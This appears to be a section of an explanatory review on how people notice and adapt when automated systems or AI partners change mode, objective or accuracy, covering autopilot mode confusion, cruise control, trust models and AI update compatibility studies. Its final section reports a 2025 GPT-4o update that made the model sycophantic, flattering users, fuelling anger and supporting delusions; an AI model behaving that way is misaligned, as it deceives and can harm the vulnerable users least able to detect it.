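| System neglect | Little effect | Little effect | Faster, but less than it should be | Faster, but further behind the ideal |
| Change-point learning | No direct effect | No direct effect | Faster | Faster |
| Inattention | Faster | Faster if people spend it watching | Faster | Faster if they are easier to notice |
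| Noisy thinking | Faster if effort reduces the noise | Faster | Faster if it makes the task easier to understand | Faster if they are easier to interpret |

Clearer signals should speed up revision under every explanation, so faster revision is little evidence for any particular cause. Comparing people with an ideal observer is more useful. If people neglect the system that produces the signals, clearer signals will make them revise faster but leave them further behind the ideal observer, as in Massey and Wu's first study.

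Results on incentives are mixed. Participants in Phillips and Edwards's experiments learned more when they were paid, and those in the bus task adjusted further when they lost points for errors. But in a 1979 change-detection study cited by Massey and Wu, varying the payoffs had little effect on what people did. Effort may matter more in some tasks than in others.

One objection to the theory that people stop early to save effort is that any delay can look rational if we assume that thinking takes enough effort. If a packer stops at an error of 8.4, we can infer that the effort of a step was equivalent to about 2 points, and if the packer stops at 16.4, about 4 points. But an estimate of effort worked out from the packer's behaviour can't then explain that same behaviour.

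*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) presents its approach as a general way to understand human thinking. Researchers assume which mental operations people have and how much effort each takes, derive the best strategy, and test it against behaviour. If the predictions fail, they revise the assumptions. Scientists in every field do this, but here researchers can easily rescue the theory by changing the amount of effort they assume.

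The theory is testable if researchers set the penalties before making the prediction. A packer who stops at 8.4 when the penalty is 1 point per point of error should stop at around 4 when the penalty is 2. If the packer still stops at 8.4, the theory is wrong about that packer. The bus experiment partly met this standard, because the researchers set the penalties for time and error themselves and predicted which way each would move people's answers. Röseler and colleagues' deadlines are harder for the theory to explain, because at least one of them clearly made people hurry.

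Whether it is rational to stop early also depends on whose interests count. A packer who loses nothing when a parcel misses the van has little reason to think about the robot for longer, even if the customer would have considered the extra thought worthwhile.

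## What happens when automation changes mode and the operator does not notice?

Airline pilots have a stronger reason than the packer to keep thinking about a machine's objective, because their own safety depends on it. They also train for the job, and a display in front of them shows the autopilot's mode. They still often fail to notice when the mode changes, and a lack of motivation is unlikely to be the reason.

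### The same input with a different target

An autopilot's mode determines whether it holds an altitude, a rate of descent, a speed or a planned path. Changing the mode therefore changes the autopilot's objective, though only in a limited way, because the flight still has the same destination. But an autopilot holding a speed may let the aircraft descend through an altitude that it would have held in another mode.

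The mode also determines what a pilot's input does. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots used one display to set either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. Settings of 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost the same. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft descending at 2.5 degrees loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who was wrong about the mode could descend about four times as fast as intended.

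*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007) tested whether pilots in a simulator would notice a mode change. During one approach, an experimenter triggered the vertical speed mode, and the aircraft descended steeply below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft was well off the path. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a similar mistake in the 1992 crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France. The pilots had selected the wrong units for the descent, and the display did not show which units were in use.

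Pilots can select a new mode, but the system can also switch on its own, either because it has reached a target, such as the altitude where it should level off, or because it has to keep the aircraft within safe limits. If a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 asks for too steep a climb, for example, the system stops holding the climb rate and switches to a mode that maintains a safe airspeed.

### One transition, step by step

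Sarter and Woods reconstruct a mode transition that contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. When the aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the crew had selected, the automation switched by itself to a mode for capturing that altitude. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. At most other times this would only have set a new target, but during the capture phase it also activated open descent mode.

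In open descent, the engines go to idle and the automation controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. It also ignores any altitude limits the crew programmed earlier. Without engine power, the aircraft could hold the selected speed only by descending very fast. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

The crew's mental model became wrong in two stages. When the capture phase began, the pilot's belief about what the altitude control would do became wrong. Using that control then made the pilot's belief about the aircraft's current target wrong too. Before the pilot used the control, watching the aircraft's movement would have revealed little, because both modes were taking it towards the same altitude. Only the mode display or knowledge of the 200-foot rule could have warned the pilot.

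After the second step, the engine power, the rate of descent and the mode display provided plenty of evidence of the mode change. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilot wasn't expecting one, and so may not have been watching the display closely.

Mode awareness is a person's ability to track what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Mode confusion is the mistaken belief that the system is in a different mode. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something its operator did not expect. Operators often discover their mode confusion this way.

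### What pilots know about modes

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots on a one-hour simulated flight in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. The automation changed modes as it would on a real flight, and an instructor added unusual events. The researchers recorded what the pilots did and, during quiet moments, asked them what the system would do next.

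Twenty pilots were asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle system keeps advancing the throttles to take-off power, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, and one of the four who included it immediately knew it as standard procedure without knowing the reason. Eleven of the 20 did not know what the system would do if they asked for too steep a climb.

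Pilots also had difficulty leaving a mode. Once the aircraft had locked on to the radio signals that guide it to the runway, there were three ways to leave the approach mode, and a pilot might need to do so quickly to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways and seven knew none.

Some pilots made the opposite mistake to the Bangalore crew and thought they had changed the system's objective when they hadn't. They entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. A packer who typed a new setting into the robot's menu but never pressed "save" would make the same mistake, updating their mental model while the robot's objective stayed the same.

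Experience clearly helped, but it did not fill every gap in pilots' knowledge. Sarter and Woods think pilots can manage for years with a few familiar modes, so they may never meet the situations that would expose what they don't know. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Some pilots could describe how a mode worked but did not apply that knowledge during the flight. The researchers chose events that were likely to cause trouble, so the failure rates do not show how often pilots make mistakes on ordinary flights.

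### What pilots look at

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used eye-tracking to find out whether pilots look at the mode display when it changes. According to *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), the participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400. They flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator, with normal checklists and air traffic control, and afterwards took a test on how the automation worked.

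When a mode changed, a green box appeared around its name on the display for ten seconds. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, report how often pilots had still not looked at it after 20 seconds:

| How the mode changed | Changes that pilots did not look at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected it | 34% |
| Automatically, as the pilot could expect | 31% |
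| Automatically, and less expected | 40% |

A pilot who has just selected a mode already has a good idea of what it is, so not looking may do no harm unless the control activated a different mode, as at Bangalore. The 40 per cent figure is more worrying because pilots were least likely to know about these changes already. It is only a little higher than the other figures, which suggests that an unexpected change did little to attract pilots' attention.

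Mumaw and colleagues also describe a 2006 study by Björklund and others, in which six crews flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Amsterdam to London twice. Airline policy required pilots to look at each new mode and then call it out. Of the 521 mode changes, 418 had usable eye-tracking data, and pilots did not look at 40 per cent of these within 20 seconds. They made only 146 formal callouts, and in 114 of these the pilot spoke before looking at the display. These pilots were calling out the mode they expected, so a correct callout showed that they had predicted the mode correctly but not that they had checked it.

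Pilots may pay less attention because automation is so reliable. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and others in which non-pilots had to detect failures in a simulated aircraft system. Participants detected over 70 per cent of failures when they monitored the system themselves. They detected far fewer when automation did the monitoring and they had two other tasks, but the drop disappeared when they had no other tasks. This suggests that they were shifting their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more. The system's reliability varied in this experiment, but its objective stayed the same.

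Pilots' attention can also drift away from the flight altogether. In a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, which Gouraud and colleagues also review, pilots were more likely to think about unrelated matters when the automation was doing more of the work and they did not have to interact with it. They did not generally use the free time to plan ahead.

### Looking without revising

Pilots can look at the right place and still not change what they expect. Three times in the 747 study, the researchers displayed a mode that was wrong for that phase of the flight and left it there for several minutes. About half the pilots looked at it each time, 31 cases in all, but a pilot called it out as an error in only one. Some may have noticed that the aircraft was flying normally and decided that the display didn't matter, which would have been reasonable given the evidence.

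Another event in the same study is easier to interpret. The researchers arranged for the aircraft to be in a cruise mode called VNAV ALT, which would keep it at its current altitude when it reached the point where it should begin its descent. Four of the 20 pilots changed the mode in time. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that nine of the other 16 had looked at the mode but did nothing. Many were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend and did not understand why. (For the remaining seven, either the pilot did not look or the eye-tracking data were missing.)

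Those nine pilots may have looked at the label without taking it in because their attention was elsewhere. Or they may have read it without knowing that this version of the mode would hold the altitude. In that case, reading the label would not have changed what they expected, because they thought the aircraft would descend in either mode. Neither explanation involves refusing to believe the evidence.

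Anchoring is therefore a poor explanation for most of these failures, because a pilot who never saw the new mode, or did not know what it meant, had no reason to adjust.

Missed changes and anchoring can look alike in averages. Suppose an aircraft has just switched to a mode in which it won't begin its descent automatically, and ten pilots estimate the probability that it will. Six see the change, understand it and answer zero. Four miss it and answer 100 per cent. The average is 40 per cent, as if the pilots had revised their beliefs only part of the way, although none of them did. If all ten had seen the change and were anchoring on their earlier belief, most of their answers would fall between zero and 100 per cent.

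Researchers who want to show that a person failed to revise a belief must establish that the person saw the change and knew what it meant. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye-tracking with control actions, spoken reports and tests of knowledge. The 747 study did much of this, and its results suggest that pilots missed changes and had gaps in their knowledge. It provides little evidence that pilots understood a new mode but continued to believe the old one was active.

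### Four stalls over Moscow

On 11 February 1991, the crew of an Airbus A310 had much stronger evidence than a label on a display. Their plane, flown by the East German airline Interflug, was landing in Moscow with 109 people on board. At 1,550 feet, a controller told them to abandon the landing because another aircraft was on the runway. The pilots activated the autopilot's go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away, and set it to level off at 1,640 feet as instructed.

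The autopilot began a standard climb. After 41 seconds, the captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward to lower it, wrongly believing that this disconnected the autopilot. The autopilot countered the push by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail, to raise the nose.

When the aircraft reached the selected altitude, the autopilot disconnected because of the continued force on the column, and the pilots did not notice. The captain's belief that the autopilot was off was now true, but the stabiliser was still where the autopilot had left it. With the engines at take-off power, the aircraft climbed almost vertically to 5,580 feet, lost speed and stalled. It stalled three more times in just over six minutes and reached 7,355 feet. The crew regained control after reducing power and unintentionally changing the stabiliser setting. They landed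 safely, and nobody was hurt.

German investigators found no technical fault. They concluded that the pilots did not understand the autopilot's logic in go-around mode and did not know that they had to press a button to disconnect it. Both men had flown most of their hours on the Ilyushin Il-18, an older turboprop, and the captain had only 730 hours on the A310.

This crew noticed that something was wrong. Pushing the column forward should lower the nose, so when the nose kept rising, they had strong evidence against at least one of their beliefs. They also ignored warning lights and sounds. But they had very little time, and to reach the right explanation they would have had to consider that the autopilot was opposing their inputs, which they may not have known it could do. Their behavior may not have been a refusal to give up an old belief, even if it looks like one. The investigators could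 reconstruct the aircraft's movements from its flight recorder, but had less direct evidence of what the pilots were thinking.

### When the car changes its target

Adaptive cruise control makes a similar change of target in ordinary driving. Eom and Lee (2015), in *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, explain that the system holds a set speed on an open road and automatically switches to holding a gap when there is a vehicle ahead. Typical interfaces, including those of Hyundai and Toyota at the time, grouped both under a single "active" mode. Suppose a driver sets 110 kilometres per hour and then spends ten minutes behind a lorry doing 80. If the lorry turns off, the car speeds up again to return to the 110 the driver set, which would surprise a driver who had come to think of 80 as the target.

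Drivers can also confuse two states in which the system is on but not controlling the car. The driver has to press "set" to start it in one state and "resume" to return to the earlier speed in the other.

Partial driving automation controls both speed and steering, and one can stop while the other continues. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, studied a system that could hand steering back to the driver in a sharp bend while still controlling the speed. Because the speed stayed steady, a driver could think the system was still steering. After learning how the system worked, forty drivers used it in a simulator over three weeks. Half had a basic visual display, and the other half had one that added sound and vibration and showed when the system was close to its limits. The fuller display improved mode awareness in some situations,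 but drivers who knew more about the automation did not always drive better when it stopped.

In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, Momen, de Visser and colleagues (2023) recorded conversations between people riding in a 2017 Tesla Model X on real roads. One pull on a stalk turned on speed control, and two pulls added steering. Drivers had to apply some force to the steering wheel to show they were paying attention, but force could also turn the automation off. Problems with the design came up in eight of the 18 groups whose conversations the researchers analysed. That category included more than mode confusion, and the researchers did not measure how often drivers were wrong about the mode. The car ran software version 10.2, so newer cars may behave differently.

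### How drivers' models change with experience

*The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) followed 51 drivers as they learned to use the same simulated system. One group received a correct description, another received an idealised one that left out situations the system couldn't handle, and a third was warned about problems that never occurred. Only this initial information differed between the groups. Everyone drove a 56-kilometre motorway route three times within six weeks, and the researchers measured the drivers' beliefs about the system, trust in it and acceptance of it.

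With experience, all three groups' beliefs became more like those of the group with the correct description. This is evidence against the first description having a lasting effect on beliefs, at least when a system behaves consistently and people can see its mistakes. But trust grew only in the group with correct information and in the group that had expected too many problems, which started lower. In the group that had not heard about the real problems, trust fell and did not recover.

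The drivers who got the idealised description corrected their beliefs but remained less trusting, perhaps because they felt misled. Drivers seemed to lose less trust when they knew about a problem in advance than when the same problem surprised them.

Drivers also tended to forget problems they had read about but never experienced. In this experiment, forgetting made their beliefs more accurate because the problems did not exist. But forgetting could be dangerous when a mode is real and rarely active. A driver may read in the manual that steering assistance can stop in fog, drive for a year in clear weather, and no longer remember this when fog comes.

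### Trust that lags behind performance

Trust can also change slowly when people do notice how a system is performing. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or automatically. The researchers introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust as they went along. The plant's objective did not change. Using time-series analysis, they described trust with an equation of this form:

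trust now = φ × previous trust + a₁ × performance now + a₂ × previous performance + b₁ × fault now + b₂ × previous fault + random error

The coefficient φ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of a person's earlier trust carries over. The other coefficients measure the effects of the plant's performance and the size of any fault, both now and on the previous occasion. A fault can therefore keep trust low for a while after the plant has recovered.

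For example, suppose φ is 0.6 and we ignore the terms for previous performance and faults. If a person's trust has settled at 8 out of 10 and a lasting fault would eventually bring it down to 3, their ratings would be 6, 4.8, 4.1 and 3.6 on the next four occasions. If the plant were then repaired, trust would rise just as gradually. A fixed learning rate of 0.4 would produce the same pattern.

The lag in trust isn't necessarily a mistake, because a plant's output varies. Lee and Moray's equation describes how quickly trust changed, not how quickly it should have. They also found that trust alone did not determine who controlled the plant. They proposed that people take over when they trust the automatic controllers less than their own ability, so two operators who trust the controllers equally may act differently.

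The equation also takes the plant's actual performance as its input, which works only if people can see that performance. In the 747 study, the aircraft cruised normally in a mode that would not start the descent, so the pilots saw nothing that should have lowered their trust. The first visible sign was the aircraft flying level past the point where it should have started down, and a pilot who still didn't understand the mode could easily have taken that for a fault.

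## How do people adjust when an AI partner is updated or performs differently?

Developers often replace the model behind an AI product, and the new version may fail where the old one didn't. Users therefore have less to rely on than a pilot, who can look up an unfamiliar autopilot mode because the modes stay the same from one flight to the next. An update can cause problems even when it makes the model more accurate overall. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. The system is right 95 per cent of the time, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may act on those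 mistakes.

Both versions have the same objective, to predict readmissions. The update changed where the system fails, so the doctor's mental model is now out of date, like the packer's after someone changes the robot's setting without saying so.

### When a better model makes a team worse

Update compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85, including only 70 of the original 80. The update's compatibility is 70/80, or 0.875. It has corrected 15 old mistakes and introduced 10 new ones. The new mistakes are all in cases where an experienced user had good reason to trust the model.

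A score of 0.875 is close to what chance would produce. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the new model would be right on about 85 per cent of those 80 cases. The lowest possible score is 0.81, because a model that is right on 85 of 100 cases must get at least 65 of those 80 right.

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test the effect of compatibility. Workers decided whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. At first, Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a worker who accepted everything would break even. To earn money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

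After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. They do not mention announcing the update. One group got a compatible update, which made only some of the old mistakes, for example on small blue squares. Another got an incompatible update, which made new mistakes. The compatible update raised workers' earnings above what they earned with no update, while the incompatible one lowered earnings even though Marvin had become more accurate.

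Suppose a worker knows exactly which 20 of 100 objects the old Marvin gets wrong, accepts Marvin's answer on the other 80, and earns $3.20. After the update, the worker's earnings on the next 100 objects depend on whether they have learned the new pattern of mistakes.

| Compatibility of the update | Earnings if the worker keeps the old rule | Earnings if the worker knows the new rule |
|---|---|---|
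| 1.00 | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| 0.875 | $1.20 | $3.40 |
| 0.81 | $0.20 | $3.40 |

The better model can add only 20 cents, but a worker who keeps the old rule after the least compatible update loses $3. Dropping the rule and accepting everything would earn that worker $1.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the lower earnings to workers having to learn a new rule, and performance stabilised again after the disruption. The lower earnings don't prove that workers were slow to notice the change. The first time Marvin failed on a kind of object it had always got right, the worker lost 16 cents and had strong evidence that something was different. Working out the new rule was harder because it involved three features of the objects instead of two.

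### Training a more compatible update

The usual way of training a new model takes no account of what the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for each of three problems: predicting whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would fail to repay, or a patient would die in hospital. The second model was always better at telling the outcomes apart. But compatibility, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new one also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 across the problems and the two types of model they tried.

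Their remedy is to add a penalty for new mistakes during training:

total loss = L + λ × D

Here L is the usual measure of how wrong the new model's predictions are. D is the same measure, counted only on cases the old model got right. If λ is 0, the old model has no influence. If λ is 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts twice as much as the same mistake elsewhere. The researchers found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this also teaches it the old model's mistakes.

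This remedy assumes that both versions are judged by the same objective. If a manager sets the warehouse robot to save energy, the flat route becomes the right choice for the manager, but the packer's plan for the day still depends on the robot taking the ramp. A developer who judged both versions by the new objective would count the old robot as right only on the few trips when it took the flat route. The new robot also takes the flat route on those trips, so the developer could give the update a perfect compatibility score, even though it upset nearly everything the packer expected.

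### Half the Bayesian step

The earnings of Marvin's workers showed that they had to relearn, but earnings don't measure how far a person's beliefs move after each success or failure. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* measures this over 7,200 trials with 240 participants. Each participant worked with the same simulated AI assistant on three tasks: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. The assistant's objective and its accuracy within each task did not change.

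Each task had ten trials, in an order that varied between participants. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

The study treats any carry-over of beliefs from one task to the next as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since someone who knows only that one system does all three tasks could reasonably take bad grammar checking as a hint that the system is bad in general. That inference would still mislead a person who went straight from grammar to pictures, where the AI was three times as accurate.

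The changes within each task are better evidence of slow revision. To calculate how far each person should have revised their initial belief, the researchers needed to know how firmly the person held it. So before each task, they asked participants how they would rate the AI if its next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who says the rating would barely change is treating the initial belief as if it rested on many past cases.

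Suppose a participant starts at 70 per cent and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from nine earlier cases. If the AI gets the next answer wrong, Bayes' rule gives

(0.70 × 9 + 0) / 10 = 0.63

so the rating should fall by 7 points. On average, participants' ratings moved 0.52 times as far as this benchmark required, which would be a fall of about 3.6 points. Other ways of handling inconsistent answers to the hypothetical questions gave figures between 0.47 and 0.49.

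Participants updated less than their own predictions implied. This is conservatism, as in the urn experiments, but distrust of the evidence, one of the usual explanations, fits less well here. A participant who distrusted the evidence should have said beforehand that one answer would make little difference, and the benchmark would have allowed for that. Participants may instead have overestimated how much a single answer would sway them.

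Participants let the AI answer more often when they rated it as more accurate, and less often when they were more confident in their own ability. Those who were readier to trust automation in general also gave higher ratings before they had seen any answers. Each extra point on a five-point scale of this readiness was associated with an initial rating about 8 points higher.

### Reports that did not move

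The average of one half describes few of the individual ratings. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3 per cent of ratings did not move after feedback. A slope of 1 would mean that ratings moved exactly as far as Bayes' rule requires. The slope was 0.494 across all the ratings they could compare with this benchmark, and 0.949 among ratings that moved.

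A person's belief can change even when their reported belief doesn't, so the reports don't necessarily show that people ignored most of the evidence and learned almost perfectly from the rest. Suppose a participant starts at 70 and the AI makes five mistakes in a row, each of which should lower the participant's belief by 7 points. The participant is conservative and lowers it by only 3.5 points each time, but reports it to the nearest ten.

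| Mistakes seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the participant believes | 70 | 66.5 | 63 | 59.5 | 56 | 52.5 |
| What the participant reports | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Three of the five reports don't change, and the other two change by 10 points, more than Bayes' rule requires. Yet the underlying belief changes every time, by half the correct amount. Anyone who looked only at the reports that changed would mistake this slow learner for a fast one. For this reason, Biswas and colleagues present the 0.949 as a description of the reports and do not claim that people were learning at that rate.

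Participants may also have left the slider alone because they were tired, or because a small change didn't seem worth reporting. Some may not have changed their minds at all. Participants were more likely to move their rating when an answer surprised them, which could mean either that they didn't report small changes or that only a surprising enough answer changed their minds.

Rounding probably doesn't explain why some people never changed their ratings within any task. Their initial ratings were about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, similar to everyone else's, and the answers they saw were just as surprising. By the end of a task, other participants had reduced the gap to about 21 points, but theirs was still about 30. If they had learned as much as the others, they must have ignored the slider completely, which they may have done if they were bored.

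Participants' choices could help show whether a steady rating means a steady belief. If a participant's rating stays at 70 but they start answering more questions alone, their belief has probably changed. The reanalysis includes only a simple comparison, in which ratings changed about as often whether or not people had let the AI answer.

### Advice that contradicts a strong belief

People may also leave a belief unchanged because new information agrees with it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found this in a study of how people respond to an AI's recommendations. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives.) They showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw the AI's recommendation, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely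 Under 21", and could revise their answer. The AI did not change during the experiment, and the main measure was people's beliefs about the photographs.

When participants were at least 90 per cent sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their answers moved by less than 1 percentage point on average. When they had given a probability of 10 per cent or less and the AI said "over 21", their average answer rose from 2.5 to 31.8 per cent. Participants who were closer to 50 per cent, but still leaned against the AI's answer, moved by about 8 points.

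One possible reason is that people take "more likely over 21" to mean only that the probability is above one half. Someone who already says 80 per cent then has no reason to change their estimate, while someone who says 2.5 per cent raises it part of the way towards one half. A rule of this kind, which Kovach and colleagues call weighted inertial updating, fitted the average answers better than a modified version of Bayes' rule.

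Bayes' rule implies the opposite pattern for beliefs that contradict the advice. The AI classified as over 21 about 83 per cent of the people who were over 21 and 30 per cent of those who were under, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. If its mistakes were independent of the participants' own, an "over 21" answer should raise a 2.5 per cent belief that someone is over 21 to only about 7 per cent, but a 45 per cent belief to about 69 per cent. On this calculation, people changed their beliefs far too much when they were sure and too little when they were unsure.

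However, participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50 per cent only about 62 per cent of the time. Many of those who were nearly certain probably had little reason to be, so moving far from their first answers may have been sensible.

The researchers told half the participants that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time and gave them separate accuracy figures for people over and under 21. This information made almost no difference to how participants revised their answers. Afterwards, those who had received the figures estimated the AI's overall accuracy at 68 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent among those who had not. Publishing an updated AI's accuracy might have as little effect, though the experiment did not test that.

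### New reasons for the same advice

An update can change the reasons an AI system gives without changing its advice. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) asked people to decide whether mushrooms were poisonous. An AI model made a prediction for each mushroom and highlighted the two features that contributed most to it, such as a smooth cap and closely spaced gills. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced that they were updating the model and had everyone wait ten seconds so the update would seem real. For the next 15, all participants saw the same predictions but different explanations. For one group, the updated model highlighted the same two features the old one would have. For another, it usually kept one of the two, and for a third, it kept almost none.

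The 361 participants in Wang and Yin's analysis could barely tell that the explanations had changed. Those who saw new explanations reported more change than those who saw the old ones, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. For the group whose explanations had changed most, the confidence interval included zero. Part of the reason may be that only 98 participants could correctly answer three questions about how the first version made its predictions, and people who never learned the old pattern are unlikely to notice a new one.

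The new explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model's advice or how much they said they trusted it. But among the 98 people who had understood the first version, those who perceived a larger change tended to think the model had become more accurate, although they had received no feedback about its accuracy. Those who thought it had become more accurate also trusted it more. They may have assumed that updates are improvements, and so taken a bigger change to be a bigger improvement. If so, announcing an update could make people more confident in a model that had become worse.

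Wang and Yin repeated the experiment with loans, because most people have ideas about who will fail to repay. For some participants, the AI's first version gave sensible reasons, such as the applicant's credit score, and the update replaced some or all of these with irrelevant ones, such as the month the loan began. For others, the update went the other way. The change again had no reliable effect on how often people took the advice, but this time their trust and satisfaction changed depending on whether the new reasons fit their existing beliefs better or worse than the old ones.

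People were reasonable to keep taking the advice as before, because the predictions were the same and there was no evidence that they had become less accurate. But people's opinions of the model did change, which a record of accepted advice would not have shown.

People can also adapt well to a changed partner without working out what has changed. For example, a packer who starts clearing the bench a minute later has adapted to a robot's new objective, even if the packer thinks the robot has slowed down because its motor is wearing out. In *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, Flathmann and McNeese (2022) ran a mixed-methods experiment with 60 people and found that they actively adapted to their AI teammates, even when those teammates changed. Flathmann and McNeese conclude that designers should treat human adaptation as part of the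 design, whereas earlier work often focused on making AI adapt to people.

### A robot that changes its priorities

None of the AI partners built by Bansal, Biswas, Kovach, Wang and their colleagues changed its objective. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that included a partner whose objective did change. Twenty-four students each ran three simulated missions in which a soldier searched 40 sites for threats. At each site, a robot advised the student whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which protected the soldier but took about 15 seconds to deploy. The robot's objective was to limit both harm and delay, and two weights that added up to 1 determined how much each mattered.

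In the researchers' computer simulation, a person who meets a threat unprotected loses 10 points of health, and sending the vehicle adds a time loss of 10 points. When the chance of a threat is 70 per cent, a robot that weights health at 0.7 and time at 0.3 calculates an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9 without the vehicle and 0.3 × 10 = 3 with it, so it recommends the vehicle. A robot that weights health and time equally calculates losses of 3.5 and 5, so it recommends going in unprotected. When the chance of a threat is only 30 per cent, both robots recommend going in unprotected, so a person cannot tell from this advice which priorities a robot has. In the simulations, a mismatch between the robot's weights and the person's reduced trust mainly when threats were common.

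In two of the missions with human participants, the robot kept its own weights. In the third, it estimated the student's weights from the student's choices and adopted them. Only this adaptive robot changed its objective during the interaction, and it always moved towards its estimate of the student's. Bhat and colleagues did not tell students which kind of robot they had. They measured trust, agreement with the robot's advice, workload and performance.

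Students' trust in the adaptive robot averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for the two fixed robots. They chose the recommended action at about 36 of the 40 sites with the adaptive robot and at about 28 with the fixed robots. The team's performance did not differ significantly among the three robots.

The results don't show whether students noticed the robot's priorities changing, because nobody asked what they thought its priorities were. They may not have needed to notice, since a student who assumed from the start that the robot shared their priorities would have been wrong at first and right later without revising anything. A much harder test would start with a robot that shares the student's priorities and then move its weights away from them.

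### How users noticed that ChatGPT had changed

OpenAI accidentally made roughly this harder kind of change on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

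According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on an online forum, the update combined several changes that weakened the main training signal. One was a new signal based on users' feedback, which probably encouraged the flattery. The training therefore appears to have directed the model more towards pleasing people, which would make this a change in its objective as well as its performance. OpenAI had wanted to give the model a more intuitive personality and did not intend this change, so it could hardly have warned users about the flattery in advance.

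Users noticed from ChatGPT's answers that it had changed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT had become excessively agreeable and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. Support for such ideas is strong evidence of a change. Suppose the old version praised 90 per cent of good ideas and 5 per cent of terrible ones, and the new version praises 95 and 50 per cent. The likelihood ratio in favour of a change is then about 1.06 for praise of a good idea and 10 for praise of a terrible one.

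A user can get the stronger evidence only if they know the idea is terrible. Someone who sincerely believes in a bad business plan would expect even an honest assistant to call it brilliant. The people whom flattery could harm most were therefore badly placed to detect it, although someone who tested the model with a deliberately foolish plan could have detected it in a minute or two.

The number of complaints is weak evidence of how many people noticed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them had noticed and complained, there would have been 50,000 complaints. OpenAI also began withdrawing the update after three days, before many occasional users would have had enough conversations to compare.

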